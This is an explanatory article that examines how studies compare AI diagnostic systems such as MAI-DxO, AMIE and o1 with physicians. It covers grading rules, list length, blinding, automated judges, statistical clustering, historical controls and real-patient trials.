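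The grading rule can change a score substantially. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of older models, GPT-4 named the right diagnosis in 31.7% of 104 cases. The same answers scored 71.2% when they only had to name a disease from the right chapter of ICD-10, an international classification whose chapters mostly follow body systems. That rule is too loose for judging diagnosis, but the difference of about 40 points is a reason not to compare percentages from studies with different rules.

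Each study grades its physicians and AI by the same rule, so much of the rule's effect on the comparison cancels out, though perhaps not all of it. A tired physician might write only "endocarditis," while a language model tends to include the organism and the complications. A strict rule would then favor the model, so Microsoft's decision to count a score of 4 as correct probably helped its physicians a little.

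In the AMIE study, the specialists scored 54% of the model's lists a 5, but the model's headline accuracy is 59.1%. They scored an average of about 33% of the physicians' unassisted lists a 5, close to the physicians' headline figure. By these scores, the model's lead over unassisted physicians was about 21 percentage points, compared with the 25 usually reported. McDuff and colleagues also asked the specialists where the correct diagnosis appeared on each list, and had a language model grade the lists. Their article doesn't make clear which set of marks produced the headline accuracy figures.

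### Three diagnoses against ten

The AMIE physicians had to list at least three diagnoses and could stop there, while the prompt asked the model for at least ten. Each additional diagnosis is another chance to include the correct one. If a physician lists only lymphoma, tuberculosis and sarcoidosis but would have put the correct disease fifth, she gets no credit for it in the top-10 score.

The fairest comparison uses a list length that everyone reached. Every list in the AMIE study had at least three entries, so top-3 accuracy would give both sides the same number of chances. McDuff and colleagues report that the model was more accurate than the unassisted physicians at every cutoff from top-1 to top-10, so the longer lists can't have created its lead. The check with shortened lists described earlier wasn't in the preprint's main text, so a reviewer may have asked for it.

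Lists of diagnoses can differ widely in length. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) used 75 Case Records in which the discussants had considered an average of 16.77 diagnoses. GPT-4 gave 15.45 and the older GPT-3.5 gave 30. A grader who accepted the right answer anywhere on the list would give GPT-3.5 nearly twice as many chances as the discussants. Yet GPT-3.5 had the right answer among its first three in only 24% of cases, compared with 42% for GPT-4.

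Researchers could require everyone to give ten diagnoses. A doctor who is sure after three would have to add seven more, but they couldn't lower her top-10 score. Microsoft avoided the problem of unequal list lengths by asking for one diagnosis.

### Hiding the source from graders

A grader who knows whether an answer came from a physician or an AI may score it differently. One who distrusts AI might accept a borderline answer, such as "bacterial endocarditis", from a colleague but reject it from an AI, while one impressed by AI might do the opposite. Borderline answers leave the most room for this bias.

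McDuff and colleagues put the lists in an order that revealed nothing about their source, checked them for obvious formatting differences, and didn't tell the specialists that some might come from an AI model. But each specialist graded five lists for a case, and four of them were before-and-after pairs from two physicians. The two lists in a pair must often have looked alike, so an attentive specialist could have noticed that the fifth list was different and had ten entries. McDuff and colleagues accept that graders might have guessed that the lists had different sources, but doubt that this affected the results, partly because their automated grader wasn't given the sources either and found the same trends.

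A bigger weakness is that only one specialist graded each case, so nobody can tell from the study how often a second would have graded the same list differently.

Physicians are also expensive graders, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Microsoft used OpenAI's o3, which had the full case file and compared each answer with the correct diagnosis using a rubric that physicians had written. The best versions of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the grading might have been biased toward answers worded like o3's own.

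To check the judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 56 answers from the most accurate version of the system and 56 from the human physicians, one for each case. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the physicians', so the judge seems to have been less reliable on the system's answers.

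Kappa is lower for the system's answers than for the humans' mostly because of how it is calculated. The judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 answers. The paper doesn't report how the five were divided, but the two kappas are consistent with three disagreements on the system's answers and two on the humans'. Agreement would then be 95% and 96%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when two graders both mark nearly everything correct, as they did with the system's answers. Chance agreement would be about 82% for those answers, so kappa is (0.946 − 0.821) ÷ (1 − 0.821), or 0.70. For the human answers, which were mostly wrong, chance agreement would be about 73%.

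In four of the five disagreements, Microsoft's physicians thought the judge had marked a correct answer wrong. The check shows no sign that o3 graded its own answers leniently, and correcting all five disagreements would change each side's score by at most three answers out of 56. But the check was small, and only about nine of the 56 human answers were correct, so the judge had few chances to reject a correct answer from a physician.

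Other automated judges saw less information or agreed less well with physicians. The AMIE study's judge was Med-PaLM 2, a Google model trained on medical text, which saw only the proposed diagnosis and the correct one and had to answer yes or no. Its kappa with human graders was 0.631. GPT-4.1, the judge that Buckley and colleagues used, had 86% agreement with physicians on 1,467 lists that both had marked. Errors in one mark out of seven could shift a score by several points if most went in the same direction.

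### Why 764 answers are not 764 observations

Microsoft's physicians gave 764 diagnoses, and about 20% were right. These diagnoses concern only 56 patients, and answers about the same patient are not independent. If one generalist has never heard of Erdheim-Chester disease, the next probably hasn't either, so a 14th answer to that case adds much less information than a first answer to a new one. The 95% margin of error is therefore probably larger than the 3 or so percentage points either way that 764 independent answers would give.

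Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure it with the within-case correlation. This is 0 if knowing that one doctor got a case right tells you nothing about the next doctor, and 1 if doctors always succeed or fail together. Microsoft's paper doesn't report it, so suppose it is 0.3. The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the useful sample:

design effect = 1 + (answers per case − 1) × correlation

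The 56 cases received 764 answers, about 13.6 per case, so the design effect is 1 + 12.6 × 0.3, or about 4.8. Dividing 764 by 4.8 gives the equivalent of about 160 independent answers, which increases the margin of error to about 6 points. The physicians' accuracy could plausibly lie between 14% and 26%.

Even in the worst case, a correlation of 1, the study would have 56 independent observations and a margin of error of about 10 points. A physician score of 30% would still be far below MAI-DxO's 80%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The main doubt is whether generalists working from memory were the right comparison group, and collecting more answers from them wouldn't settle that.

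### Doctors also differ from one another

Answers also cluster by physician, because a strong diagnostician does well on many cases. Each of Microsoft's physicians gave about 36 answers, so even a small correlation between answers from the same doctor matters. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the combined design effect to about 6.6 and the margin of error to about 7 points. It would also mean that doctors' true accuracy typically differed from the average by about 9 points, which is reasonably consistent with the best physician's score of 41%.

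In a fully crossed design, every physician diagnoses every case. With that design, Microsoft would have collected 1,176 answers, 412 more than it did. Under the same assumptions, the margin would still have been about 7 points, because the extra answers would have added no new patients or doctors. Spreading the original workload over twice as many cases would have reduced the margin to about 6 points.

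A fully crossed design is still useful because it separates the difficulty of the cases from the skill of the physicians. Every physician works on the same cases, so one who scores lower than her colleagues can't have been assigned harder ones.

The AMIE study was far from fully crossed. Each of its ten pairs of physicians had its own set of about 30 cases, so if one pair scored 20% and another 45%, the difference could come from the doctors or the cases. This design let 20 physicians cover 302 cases. Under the same assumed correlations, their 604 unassisted lists carry about as much information as 220 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either side of the 33.6% score.

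The AI score also has a margin of error, about 10 points either way for a score of 80% on the 56 cases that the physicians also worked on. If the errors in the AI and physician scores were unrelated, the gap between them would be 60 points, give or take about 13. But hard cases should lower both scores, so comparing them case by case would probably give a narrower margin.

### Three unequal comparisons in the MAI-DxO study

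The AI was scored on 304 cases and the physicians on only 56. This difference puts the AI at a disadvantage here, but in another study it could give the AI an advantage that readers miss. The 56 cases are also a cleaner test because the developers had used the other 248 while building the system. A table with both scores on the 56 cases would have been simpler.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024) has a more equal design. Four hospital doctors and several language models diagnosed the same 80 patients, and the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over 20 runs so the result wouldn't depend on one lucky run. They also reported how much the doctors varied. German doctors still in training averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American scored 92.5%. The models, which are now old, scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average.

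Microsoft's most accurate result came from its ensemble, while each physician had only one attempt. A single run should be compared with one physician, and an ensemble with the pooled answers of several physicians. Using the ensemble made little difference here, because a single run was almost as accurate.

The best physician's 41% is a poor estimate of the limit of what a good doctor can do on these cases, partly because the highest of 21 scores reflects some luck. If all 21 physicians were equally skilled, with a true accuracy of 20%, the luckiest would probably still score around 30% on 36 cases. Her score on a new set of cases would probably fall back toward 20%.

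The other problem is that these 21 physicians were generalists, and the best diagnosticians are more likely to be found elsewhere. The top score of 41% therefore probably overstates that physician's own skill and understates how well the best available doctors would do. Microsoft could remove the luck by identifying the best physician on half of the cases and reporting her score on the other half, but it would have to recruit top diagnosticians to learn how well they do.

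### Physician scores from an earlier study

A historical control is a physician score that researchers take from an earlier study instead of measuring it alongside the AI. Using one saves a lot of money, but the comparison is reliable only if the old and new tests are nearly the same.

Buckley and colleagues borrowed physician scores from the AMIE study for the first version of their paper, released in September 2025. They tested models on CPC-Bench, their set of ten tasks drawn mostly from the Case Records. For the diagnosis task, they compared o3's score with the scores the AMIE study's 20 internists got after searching for information.

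| | o3 | AMIE internists after search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 377, from 2015 to early 2025 | 302, from 2013 to 2023 |
| Material | Text | Text, admission images and laboratory tables |
| Length of list | Ten diagnoses | Median of seven |
| Automated judge | GPT-4.1 | Med-PaLM 2, alongside specialist graders |
| Top-1 accuracy | 60% | 24% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 84% | 45% |

From this they concluded that language models "exceed physician performance on complex text-based differential diagnosis." They stated that the physicians came from a prior study with a different number of cases, but they reported the comparison in one sentence and did not discuss the other differences there.

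Some of those differences favored the internists, who had images and tables that o3 didn't. The longer lists favored o3, but only on top-10 accuracy. The grading could have favored either side, and differences in grading can change measured accuracy. When McDuff and colleagues estimated GPT-4's accuracy on 70 Case Records that another team had already used, their figures didn't match the other team's. They thought the likely reason was disagreement about how specific a diagnosis must be to count.

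Such differences seem unlikely to account for the whole 36-point gap in top-1 accuracy between o3 and the internists. o3 would probably have beaten these 20 doctors on the same cases too, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

A better comparison might not need new physicians. The two sets of cases overlap for most of the years from 2015 to 2023, and the AMIE article comes with a data file of diagnosis lists. If that file includes the internists' lists, Buckley and colleagues could select the shared cases and have GPT-4.1 grade both the internists' lists and o3's. They could also shorten o3's lists to match the internists' in length, which would leave only the difference in material.

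The 2026 version of the paper uses the phrase "discussant-level" accuracy. This is a higher standard than the performance of 20 internists, but the main text doesn't report how many cases the discussants diagnosed correctly, which is needed to support the claim.

Historical controls can be closely matched. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with the physicians from Goh's trial on the same six unpublished cases. But even a well-matched control goes out of date. Search engines now show AI summaries, so an old score for "physicians with search" no longer reflects what search can do for a physician.

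### Votes from journal readers

In *Use of GPT-4 to diagnose complex clinical cases* (2023), Eriksen, Möller and Ryg used a human score that took even less work to obtain. They gave GPT-4 published case challenges in which readers of a medical journal had voted online for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4 was right in 57% of cases and did better than 99.98% of "simulated human readers."

News reports give more details. Hagen reports in *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases* that there were 38 cases and the readers were right 36% of the time. She gives GPT-4's accuracy as 52.7%, but the study's abstract gives 57%. The abstract is the better source, though the lower figure may come from another version of the paper or the model. Foley reports 248,614 reader votes in *GPT-4 Outperformed Simulated Human Readers in Diagnosing Complex Clinical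 Cases*.

Clustering matters even more here than in Microsoft's study, because the nearly quarter of a million votes cover only 38 cases, or about 6,500 votes per case. With the same assumed correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 127 independent answers, fewer than the roughly 160 from Microsoft's 21 physicians. A million more votes on the same cases would add almost no information.

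The figure of 99.98% needs even more caution because it is based on simulated readers, which Eriksen and colleagues generated from the online answers. The obvious method is to give each simulated reader a random vote from each case's poll. If they did this, every simulated reader had the same underlying skill, and their total scores would cluster around 36%.

Real readers differ in skill. If half were experienced doctors who averaged 60% correct and half were casual visitors who averaged 12%, the overall average would be 36%, but about a third of all readers would do better than GPT-4's 57%. A simulation that mixed everyone's votes would replace both groups with readers who mostly score near 36%, and GPT-4 would seem to beat nearly all of them. The votes therefore can't show where GPT-4 would rank among doctors.

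### What to report about the physicians

Guidance on human baselines has begun to appear, including recommendations that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for AI developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its subject is far from diagnosis, but its requirements for human comparisons would suit these studies well. Developers should report:

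- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the developers recruited them
- what resources the participants could use
- how the participants scored, and any differences between their test and the AI's

Researchers should give a reason if they summarize the human scores differently from the model's, for example by reporting the best person's score instead of the average. If they have no human comparison, they should explain why.

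Microsoft's 2025 paper would do fairly well under *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It gives the number of physicians, their type of practice and experience, and the rules about outside resources, although it doesn't explain how the researchers found them. The AMIE article also covers recruitment, stating that vendor companies supplied the physicians. The first CPC-Bench paper would have needed the most changes. Its single sentence about the 20 internists would have had to list the differences in cases, material and grading so that readers could judge how much of the 36-point gap to believe.

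## Physician comparisons on simulated consultations and real patients

Most of the physician scores so far come from written cases that other doctors had already investigated. Physicians might do better against AI if they could question the patient, or if the patients had common illnesses. Researchers have tested this with actors, with emergency department records and, on a small scale, with patients in a clinic. AI still did better when it and the physicians worked from the same text, but it had no clear lead in the clinic, where the physicians could examine their patients.

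### Typed consultations with actors

The better-known version of Google's AMIE interviews patients by text chat. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, compared it with 20 board-certified primary care physicians in Canada and India, who had a median of seven years' experience after residency. The study took its format from the objective structured clinical examination, a common exam for medical trainees in which actors play patients.

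Actors played 159 scripted patients. Each patient had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order, and nobody told the actors which was which. AMIE and the physician then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Specialists again served only as graders, with three from the relevant field grading both without knowing the source.

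AMIE was more accurate than the physicians at every list length from top-1 to top-10. All the differences were statistically significant, though the article plots the results without stating the percentages. The physicians' lists were shorter, with 5.4 diagnoses on average, but that can't explain AMIE's lead on top-1 or top-3. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 quality measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

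Tu and colleagues then had AMIE diagnose the patients from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. According to an automated grader, its diagnosis lists were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians' lists. The physicians had apparently asked questions as useful as AMIE's but were worse at recognizing the disease from the answers, a skill that written cases also test. The MAI-DxO study couldn't separate that skill from skill at asking questions.

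### How typed chat may hold physicians back

Doctors normally question patients in person, by phone or by video. In typed chat, they can't hear or see the patient, and typing is slow. A physician who types with two fingers may ask half as many questions in 20 minutes as she would aloud. Each round of AMIE's training also produced more than 11,000 typed conversations with simulated patients, while the physicians had two pilot sessions to practice in this format.

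In the transcript test, AMIE diagnosed well from the physicians' chats, so slow typing hadn't kept the physicians from getting the key facts. This limits how much of AMIE's lead typing can explain. But a doctor composing polite messages may have less attention for the diagnosis, and Tu and colleagues accept that the physicians might have done better with proper training.

Consulting by typed message probably affected the ratings of empathy and manner more than the diagnoses. AMIE's messages were much longer than the physicians', and a long, well-organized reply can suggest that the writer took more care. Physicians who show concern mainly through their voice and expression could not do so in text.

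Researchers could test how much the medium matters by having half the physicians consult by video. Video would still restore only part of what a doctor normally notices, because actors can imitate a worried expression but not signs such as a rash. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a later AMIE study, followed each scripted patient through three consultations about two days apart, but its physicians also had to type.

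Using actors also let researchers include patients with nothing seriously wrong, which case records can't do. Ten scenarios had no new illness of concern, such as a patient whose constipation had already cleared up. AMIE seemed to keep its lead on these, but ten are too few to tell. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), had 149 scenarios, so these ten were apparently added for the journal version. Most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out, and the study provides little evidence of how well AMIE would do that.

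### Who the "hundreds of physicians" were

In a 2026 *Science* article testing OpenAI's o1 models, Brodeur and colleagues describe a baseline of "hundreds of physicians." These physicians were historical controls from earlier studies. Only two physicians diagnosed patients for the new study, in an emergency department experiment.

Besides the comparison on Goh's six cases, described earlier, two comparisons with earlier physicians have simple scores:

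| Task | Physicians | Physicians' score | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning in 20 teaching cases | Attendings | Perfect marks on 35% of write-ups | Perfect marks on 98% |
| | Residents | Perfect marks on 22% | |
| Managing five patients | 46 with their usual resources | 34% | 89% |

Most of the people in the baseline were 553 practitioners who had estimated the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases, without making diagnoses. Sixty-one of them were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than o1-preview's. The model did about as well as the older GPT-4 overall and clearly better than the clinicians on one question about heart disease.

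For Case Records, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's scores with those of the internists in the AMIE case-record study, using only the 101 cases that both studies included. This comparison is more closely matched than the one in the first CPC-Bench paper. o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues don't say in the main article whether the physicians' score came from their unassisted lists or from the more accurate ones they wrote after searching.

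The result for managing patients, 89% against 34%, is the hardest to interpret. The physicians' answers came from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the journal version of the management trial mentioned earlier. According to allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the scoring rubric awards points for 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that orders ten extra tests along with the one that matters would therefore get at least as many points as a doctor who orders only the one that matters.

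Long answers probably don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also tends to write long answers and scored only 42% on the same rubric. But the score doesn't measure how many of o1-preview's suggestions a hospital would have been wise to follow.

As a measure closer to safety, the researchers also counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared on each list for 18 of the teaching cases when only the triage information was available. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the attendings, the residents or GPT-4. With so few cases, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

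### Second opinions on emergency patients

The emergency department experiment used real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose 80 patients who had arrived during a two-week period and were then admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. They analyzed 79 of these patients in the preprint and 76 in the *Science* version, with similar results.

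OpenAI's o1 and two attending internists read what the record contained at three stages of care:

- at triage, the nurse's notes, the main complaint and the vital signs
- after the emergency physician's evaluation, the history, examination, scans and laboratory results
- on admission, the notes of the ward or intensive care team

At each stage, they wrote a list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers kept the first five. Two other internists had worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the complete record, including follow-up visits. They graded the lists on a version of the Bond scale. A list counted as correct if it included the final diagnosis or something very close to it, a looser rule than the one in the AMIE case-record study.

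| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 scored highest at every stage, but its lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at triage to two at admission. By then, the two physicians differed more from each other than the better one did from o1. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages.

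The blinding worked well. The researchers used a language model to spell out abbreviations and put all the lists in the same format. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

The physician arm is a weaker part of the design because two doctors, both internists, can't represent physicians in general. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a post on the blog youcanknowthings, objects that emergency physicians have far more practice at building a differential from very little information. The results are consistent with that objection, since the gap was widest at triage, which internists rarely do, and narrowest at admission to a medical ward, which is their normal work. But more information was also available at each later stage, so the study can't show whether the added information or the internists'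 familiarity with the work narrowed the gap.

According to the preprint, the physicians used only the information provided at each stage. This probably means they couldn't look things up, though the restriction may have applied only to information about the patient.

Some news coverage misdescribed the physician arm. KIOS's headline, quoted in part earlier, said that AI had done better than "ER doctors," but the comparison included none. Michigan Public's nearly identical headline, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), is accurate because it leaves out "ER." Angelo (2026) correctly reports in the text of *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that the AI was compared with two internal medicine attendings, but the headline says only "physicians."

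Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* includes a more basic objection from Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey. According to the press release, AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions," but the task was to write a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point when discussing their study's limitations. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, and they can often do this well without knowing the exact diagnosis.

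### The treating doctors' notes

All the information o1 and the two internists received about these patients came from other clinicians. Even the triage record included a presumptive diagnosis. The later notes contained the treating doctors' reasoning and, on admission, their assessment and plan.

If an emergency physician writes that a breathless patient probably has a blood clot in the lung, anyone who reads that note will put a clot at the top of the list. When the scan confirms the clot, the reader's second opinion is correct even though the reader has done very little diagnosis. If the emergency physician suspected the wrong disease, the note could just as easily mislead both the AI and the internists.

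The scores may have converged at admission partly because the record by then often contained a good answer that a reader could adopt. With a Case Record, researchers can avoid most of this problem by withholding the discussant's differential.

It also means that the study left out the most interesting physicians, the ones treating the patients. Their opinions were already in the notes, so the same graders could have scored them at each stage. The main article doesn't report such a score, so we can't tell whether o1's second opinion improved on theirs. Researchers could also rerun o1 on notes with the treating physicians' conclusions removed to see how much it had relied on them.

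### AMIE with patients in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with patients at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE interviewed patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and physicians then saw them in person or by video or phone. The researchers called the comparison "fair" because AMIE and the physicians each worked in their natural form.

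The researchers analyzed 98 patients. The comparison group was the clinic's own staff. Of the original 100 patients, 62 had appointments with attending physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners, so calling the group "primary care physicians" is slightly inaccurate.

These clinicians could use the patient's records and order tests, and those who saw patients in person could also examine them. AMIE had only its chat with the patient. The clinicians also received the transcript of that chat, with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it.

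Afterward, the researchers extracted the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the charts. For each patient, three internists compared them with AMIE's, without being told which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. They rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and more cost-effective.

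The blinding was weaker here than in the emergency study. The evaluators guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). This could have influenced the ratings in either direction.

The researchers also shortened the longer list in each pair, usually AMIE's, to match the other. This was a sensible way to hide the source, but long lists can lead to unnecessary tests, and shortening them removed some of the evidence of that problem. AMIE's lower ratings for cost and practicality suggest that the problem remained. This may be partly because AMIE couldn't examine anyone, so it had to keep more possibilities open.

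The clinic result doesn't show that AI and physicians are equally good at diagnosis, because the clinicians had more information, including AMIE's own suggestions. AMIE did well to come so close without an examination or the records. However, doctors write charts to care for patients, so they may leave out diagnoses they considered and dismissed.

### When the treating doctor supplies the answer

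AMIE listed the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). Three internists determined the final diagnosis by reading each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. The internists hadn't seen AMIE's output, but many of the doctors who wrote the charts had.

In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the score for those cases measures AMIE's agreement with the doctor more than its accuracy. For example, AMIE might suggest a viral infection for a patient with a cough, and the doctor might read the suggestion, agree, and record that diagnosis. If the cough goes away, AMIE gets credit for a correct answer. That answer is probably right, but another mild illness could have gone away just as quickly.

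Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues checked whether unconfirmed diagnoses could explain AMIE's score by looking separately at the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. AMIE's accuracy was still high in that group. It tended to be a little lower than in the other patients, but the difference wasn't significant, so unconfirmed diagnoses probably don't explain most of the score.

They make a fair accuracy score for the physicians almost impossible, because a doctor can hardly be wrong if her own conclusion becomes the final diagnosis. This may be why the study compares quality ratings for AMIE and the physicians but reports an accuracy percentage only for AMIE.

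Researchers could require a confirming test for every patient, but doctors don't normally order a scan for a cold, and excluding patients without a test would remove many of the ordinary cases that make a clinic study worthwhile. Case Records have firm answers but very ill patients, so their strengths and weaknesses are nearly the opposite of a clinic study's.

### Comparison with the case-record results

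The AI's lead over physicians is fairly consistent when both work from the same text. It appeared with Case Records, with typed consultations and, at the first two stages, with emergency notes. It therefore can't come only from rare diseases. Memorization of published cases can't fully explain it either, because the emergency patients' records were unpublished.

However, the lead over the two internists was much smaller than the leads on Case Records. The internists did far better on emergency patients than generalists usually do on CPCs, as we would expect with more ordinary illnesses, five guesses and a looser grading rule. The real patients may also have been harder for the AI. Under the same grading rule, o1-preview was correct on 89% of 70 Case Records, while o1 was correct on between 67% and 82% of the emergency patients. The models and list lengths differed, and a triage note contains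 much less than a CPC, but a high score on Case Records doesn't guarantee the same score in a hospital.

Microsoft's system had a larger lead on emergency admissions, about 34 points, but the generalists it was compared with had to ask for each finding and commit to one diagnosis. The two internists in Boston could read notes from doctors who had already gathered the findings, and they could give several diagnoses. Design choices like these heavily affect the size of the lead on "real emergency cases."

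The clinic study's results differ most from the case-record findings, but the illnesses were also milder, the doctors could examine many of the patients, and most of the doctors had AMIE's suggestions. Any of these differences could have removed a lead that AMIE would have had on written cases.

Even this study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, and participants needed a computer and had to be willing to chat with an AI. The emergency study, like Microsoft's, included only people ill enough to be admitted, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

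A larger clinic study could solve some of these problems without making doctors work in an unfamiliar way. Each doctor would write a short ranked list right after seeing the patient, then open the AI's list. That would keep the two opinions independent and give the researchers something better than a chart to grade. They could follow the patients for several months and report separately on those with a confirmed diagnosis, those who got better without one, and those who came back with something both the doctor and the AI had missed.
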